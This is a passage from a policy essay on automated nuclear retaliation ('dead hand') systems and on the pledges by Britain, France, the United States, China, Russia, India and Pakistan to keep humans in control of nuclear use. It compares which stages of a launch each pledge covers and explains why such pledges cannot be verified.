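This is evidence for the psychology behind the dead-hand argument, though not quite for the argument itself. The respondents reacted to an imaginary crisis, and politicians in a real one would have intelligence, allies and much more fear. The threat in the scenario was also meant to help an aggressor keep what it had seized, whereas Lowther and McGiffin want to prevent an attack on the United States. Schwartz and Horowitz treat their result as a warning and call such systems "incredibly dangerous".

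### The risk of an accident

A dead hand is credible because nobody can stop it, even after a false alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article on the costs and benefits of combining the two, describes worries about accidental or inadvertent escalation as "not unfounded", though it treats them as a small part of what analysts should discuss. For automated retaliation, these worries are central.

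The illustrative figures used earlier are one false alarm every ten years and one real attack every thousand. Over a thousand years, a dead hand that deterred every real attack would prevent one war and face about 100 false alarms. If it launched only when it both detected an attack and lost contact with the country's leaders, a loss of contact during just one false alarm would still start a war, and the country would be no better off than without the system.

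Suppose false alarms and communications outages are independent, and communications are down for a total of one hour a year. The chance that communications are down at the moment of a given false alarm is then about 1 in 8,800, and the chance of even one such coincidence in a thousand years is only about 1 percent. A defender of the dead hand could fairly say that this small risk is worth taking to prevent a nuclear war.

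But the failures might well be related. A cyberattack, a software fault or a conventional strike on shared command links could both produce a false warning and cut off the leadership at once. If that happened in one false alarm out of 100, it would cancel the dead hand's whole advantage. The assumption of perfect deterrence is also far too favorable, because a dead hand adds little deterrence against an enemy who already expects retaliation. If it would deter only one attack in ten, one such joint failure in every 1,000 false alarms would be enough to cancel its advantage. Nobody could show by testing that the true rate is lower than that.

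Leaders could switch the system on only during a crisis, leaving less time for something to go wrong. But hackers and conventional forces are most likely to be interfering with satellites and communications during a crisis. Keeping an official at the end of the chain, as the Soviet Union did, helps more. However, that official would have to judge the alarm after losing contact with the leadership and perhaps also with the sensor sites, whose data exposed the false alarm of 1980.

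To discourage an attack on the leadership without automating retaliation, the government can keep the president's successors in different places and give them communications that are hard to destroy, so that someone with legal authority survives to decide. Retaliation would still be likely. This arrangement might deter slightly less than a machine would, but it is safer because the survivor can still ask whether the attack was real.

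An American dead hand would also do little to reduce the danger in the Estonia scenario. If Russia automated its threats, an automated American system would not make those threats less believable, and either system could start a war by mistake. It would help more if Russia kept a promise like the American one.

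## Similar pledges by Britain, France, China and others

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made statements about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, or of weapons in general. The Arms Control Association, which collects these statements, lists none from Israel or North Korea. The statements sound alike, but most cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons and leave out the warnings and analysis that lead up to it.

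### The three-power paper

Britain was the first to make such a pledge. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, the government promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "at all times", "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". It also urged the other nuclear powers to make similar commitments. The British pledge refers explicitly to AI, which the NPR never mentions, and leaves room to use AI in nuclear systems.

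"Political control" concerns who is in charge, and it rules out a launch decided by a machine or by an officer acting alone. This fits Britain's preparations for the destruction of its government. Each new prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the missile submarines, who open them only if they conclude that the government has been wiped out. The prime minister has then made the political choice in advance, and a person on the submarine judges whether the time has come to carry it out. But the phrase offers little protection against false missile warnings from software, because a prime minister who believes such a warning and orders a launch is still exercising political control.

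Britain's joint paper with France and the United States, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), followed within weeks. It is dated 29 July, three days before the NPT Review Conference opened in New York and three months before the Pentagon published the NPR. In it, the three countries promise to keep "human control and involvement" in every action that is "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons.

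Most of this pledge matches the NPR word for word, including "informing" and the troublesome "critical". "Sovereign decisions" replaces the president's decisions because in Britain the prime minister decides, and it is probably also meant to show that each country decides for itself. The pledge omits the NPR's "in all cases" and its reference to both starting and stopping nuclear use.

The bigger change is from a human "in the loop" to "human control and involvement". The Pentagon has a definition of "in the loop" for conventional weapons, but not of "control". A government could argue that an officer with a stop button controls the system, although that officer would only be "on the loop". But control also suggests that the person understands what the machine is doing, and an officer who approves a warning without being able to check it has little control. The joint wording is therefore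 looder about procedure, but critics who favor a broad reading of the American pledge could find more support in it.

The human control clause is one of nine items in a list of ways to reduce nuclear risk. Another commits the three governments to procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information" in a crisis. Human control depends on that time, since a person who can't check a warning has little control over the decision.

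The three governments offered the list as a starting point for measures that the whole Review Conference might endorse, but the conference ended without an agreed document. The paper condemned Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression" in Ukraine, so Russia was unlikely to endorse it as written. France cited the commitment again in its national report to the 2026 Review Conference, where the United States repeated its own version.

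### The Seoul blueprint

The three-power wording reached many more countries in September 2024, at a summit in Seoul on responsible military use of AI. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a non-binding "blueprint for action". China attended but did not adopt it. The organizers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

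The blueprint repeats the three-power clause almost exactly, including the word "informing". But where the three governments had written that they "will maintain" human control, the countries in Seoul agreed that it is "especially crucial to maintain" it, which doesn't commit them to do anything. Most of the 60 countries have no nuclear weapons, so for them the clause is in effect a request to those that do.

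Pakistan endorsed the blueprint, as did the United States, Britain and France. It was the only nuclear-armed state outside that group of allies to accept a text that covers informing decisions about nuclear weapons as well as making them.

### What China accepted in 2024

China resisted making a similar pledge for some time. In the summer of 2024 Tarun Chhabra, a technology official on the US National Security Council, said that all countries should agree to keep autonomous systems away from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. In its account of private talks, the White House had said that Beijing refused to make such a commitment. Experts told GZERO Media that China had signaled at the United Nations that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had avoided saying so directly about nuclear weapons.

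Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to one sentence in the White House summary, both saw a need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never made this statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it an important first step for two nuclear powers in dealing with a long-term strategic risk.

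The sentence covers only "the decision" to use nuclear weapons. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had wanted Washington to seek a similar statement from China, that only humans may authorize nuclear use. The sentence covers much less than the clause China had declined to adopt in Seoul. Humans would still control the decision if Chinese software reported an American missile attack with 95 percent confidence, no officer could examine the reasons, and Xi personally ordered retaliation.

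This gap matters more as China changes its forces. A country that plans to retaliate only after nuclear weapons have landed on it has little need to trust a warning system, because the explosions confirm the attack. In its 2026 yearbook, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports that China has made progress on launch-on-warning systems, which would let it fire before incoming missiles arrive, and has raised the readiness of some silo-based missiles. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026), which summarizes the yearbook, suggests that China may be moving toward an "early warning counter strike strategy". If so, Chinese leaders will come to depend on warning systems, which the Lima sentence does not cover.

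China's next statement, in a November 2025 white paper on arms control, was broader but not clearly stronger. Writing about weapons in general, Beijing said that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control to prevent unauthorized actions. Responsibility is weaker than control, since a commander can be responsible for a system that acted by itself. Preventing unauthorized actions also does not prevent an authorized launch based on a false alarm.

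### From Washington to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI again at their Washington summit in September 2026. Xi called for AI to stay "under human control", as quoted in the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), but he was referring to AI in general. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and to open a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

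A channel like this could help if one side warned the other that a system had malfunctioned. It would be less useful during a false alarm, because a government that had launched a real attack would also deny it. The channel may not cover nuclear warning systems either. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

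The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump told NBC afterward that both men thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that, under the leaders' agreement, humans should "always be involved" when AI makes military decisions, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He added that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". His remarks appear in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

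If Bessent described it accurately, the understanding is broader than Lima's because it also covers conventional operations, and any nuclear strike would surely count as a major operation. But its standard is lower. In Lima the leaders spoke of human *control*, while Bessent spoke of a human being *involved*, which would include an officer who could only cancel an attack that a machine had begun. His first version even describes the machine making decisions with a human nearby. He was speaking off the cuff on television, so his words shouldn't be read as closely as a treaty, but they are the most detailed account of the agreement in the press reports. They also come from the head of the Treasury, who does not run the armed forces. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen,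 2026).

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that day. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials, and nuclear war, and does not mention AI or human control. The leaders repeated the January 2022 affirmation by all five nuclear powers in the NPT that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

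The omission does not contradict Bessent, because Trump and Xi had met separately, but it means Russia either passed up an easy chance to join them or never received one. The promised dialogue could still take up the subject. However, Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the leaders gave no time frame for it, and that Putin told reporters nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions.

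### Russia, India and Pakistan

Russia has made its own promise, but it is vague. In its national report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference, Russia wrote that human involvement and judgment have "a decisive role" in matters of nuclear weapons, under strict oversight by the country's top leaders. The English text is an unofficial machine translation, so the exact wording may be unreliable. Even so, the statement could allow a system like the Soviet Perimeter, in which an official would have made the decisive judgment, but only after the machine had determined when to give that official launch authority and provided the grounds for a launch.

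In an earlier submission to the United Nations, Russia called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint", but objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. The complaint is fair, though it also suits a government that wants no new rules. Washington had made a similar complaint about "human in the loop".

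India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Like the Lima sentence, this covers only the decision. India long stored its warheads apart from its missiles, so people had to bring the two together before a launch, and the delay gave them time to find a mistake. SIPRI believes that India had no warheads deployed on missiles in January 2025 and twelve a year later. Without that delay for those twelve, preventing a mistaken launch depends more on humans controlling the decision, as Misri promised.

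Pakistan told the United Nations that it supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and wants all nuclear-armed states to endorse the principle. This wording also covers only the decision itself, although Pakistan had accepted the longer clause in Seoul.

The NPT Review Conference was the obvious place to combine these statements because it brings the five recognized nuclear powers together with most other countries, although India and Pakistan are not parties. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. It failed because of a dispute about Iran's nuclear program and the US-Israeli war on Iran, so the outcome doesn't show whether the delegates could have agreed on human control.

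Countries without nuclear weapons have continued to press the nuclear-armed states. On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all of those states to ensure human control. They warned about AI in early-warning systems as well as in command and control, which raised the problem of AI that informs human decisions, a problem China and India had not addressed. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

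### What each text covers

The table sorts the statements by the stage of a launch they apply to. "Assumed" means the text presupposes a human decision but contains no promise of one.

| Text | Informing the decision | Deciding | Executing the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | Not mentioned | Human political control | Not mentioned separately |
| Three-power paper, July 2022 | Human control for critical actions | Assumed | Human control for critical actions |
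| US NPR, October 2022 | Human in the loop for critical actions | Assumed, since the president decides | Human in the loop for critical actions |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Human control "especially crucial" | Assumed | Human control "especially crucial" |
| Biden–Xi, November 2024 | Not mentioned | Human control | Not mentioned |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | Not mentioned | Human responsibility, for weapons in general | Weapons in general under human control |
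| India, February 2026 | Not mentioned | Human control | Not mentioned |
| Russia, 2026 | Unclear | Human judgment "decisive" | Unclear |
| Pakistan's UN submission | Not mentioned | Supports human control | Not mentioned |
| Trump–Xi, November 2026, as Bessent described it | Not mentioned | A human involved | A human involved in launching major operations |

The pledge by the United States, Britain and France hardly overlaps with the statement the United States and China made in Lima. The pledge covers the steps before and after a decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Lima statement covers only the decision itself, so it is misleading to say that the United States and China have made the same promise. China has not accepted a text that covers all three stages, though one would be easy to write.

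### Why no state can check another's promise

The pledges cannot yet be checked because the parties have not agreed on what they mean. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or guidelines for the use of AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce the principle of human control. In the spring of 2026 the United States proposed multilateral talks on subjects including transparency and risk reduction. A Chinese official replied that China had "no interest", because Beijing saw the proposal as an attempt to shift the burden of disarmament onto others. Russia's deputy foreign minister said the conditions for such talks were lacking.

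Definitions would not be enough, because compliance would also have to be verified. Arms control inspectors have traditionally counted missiles, bombers and warheads, which are large and take time to build or move. But an approval step in a computer program can be switched on while inspectors are watching and off after they leave, and satellites could not detect the change.

To prove that its system waits for a person, a government would have to show a rival how its warning and launch networks work. The rival could use that knowledge to feed the sensors false data or block a launch order. No nuclear power is likely to allow such an inspection, and any would be right to refuse, since it could cause the kind of accident the pledge is supposed to prevent.

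Even complete access to the software would not show whether a person controls what the leader hears, which is the hardest thing to verify. That control depends on how carefully officers check the machine's reports, how much time they have and whether they ever reject one. Inspectors could watch a drill, but the host country would choose the crew and the script.

Governments could still make their promises more specific by stating which steps require a person's approval, or whether two independent kinds of sensor must detect an attack before a warning reaches the leader. Rivals couldn't verify these statements, but a precise false statement is riskier than a vague one because a spy or defector might expose it. Outsiders learned much of what they know about Perimeter from former Soviet officials.

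A promise is most believable when the state would want to keep it anyway. Few leaders would willingly let a machine start a nuclear war in their name, so pledges that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons are fairly credible without inspections. That may also be why so many governments were willing to make them. Leaders don't have the same reason to limit software that reads the sensors and writes the briefing, because it gives them speed without taking away any authority. A government could rely on such software more each year and keep repeating its pledge, and its rivals would see no change.
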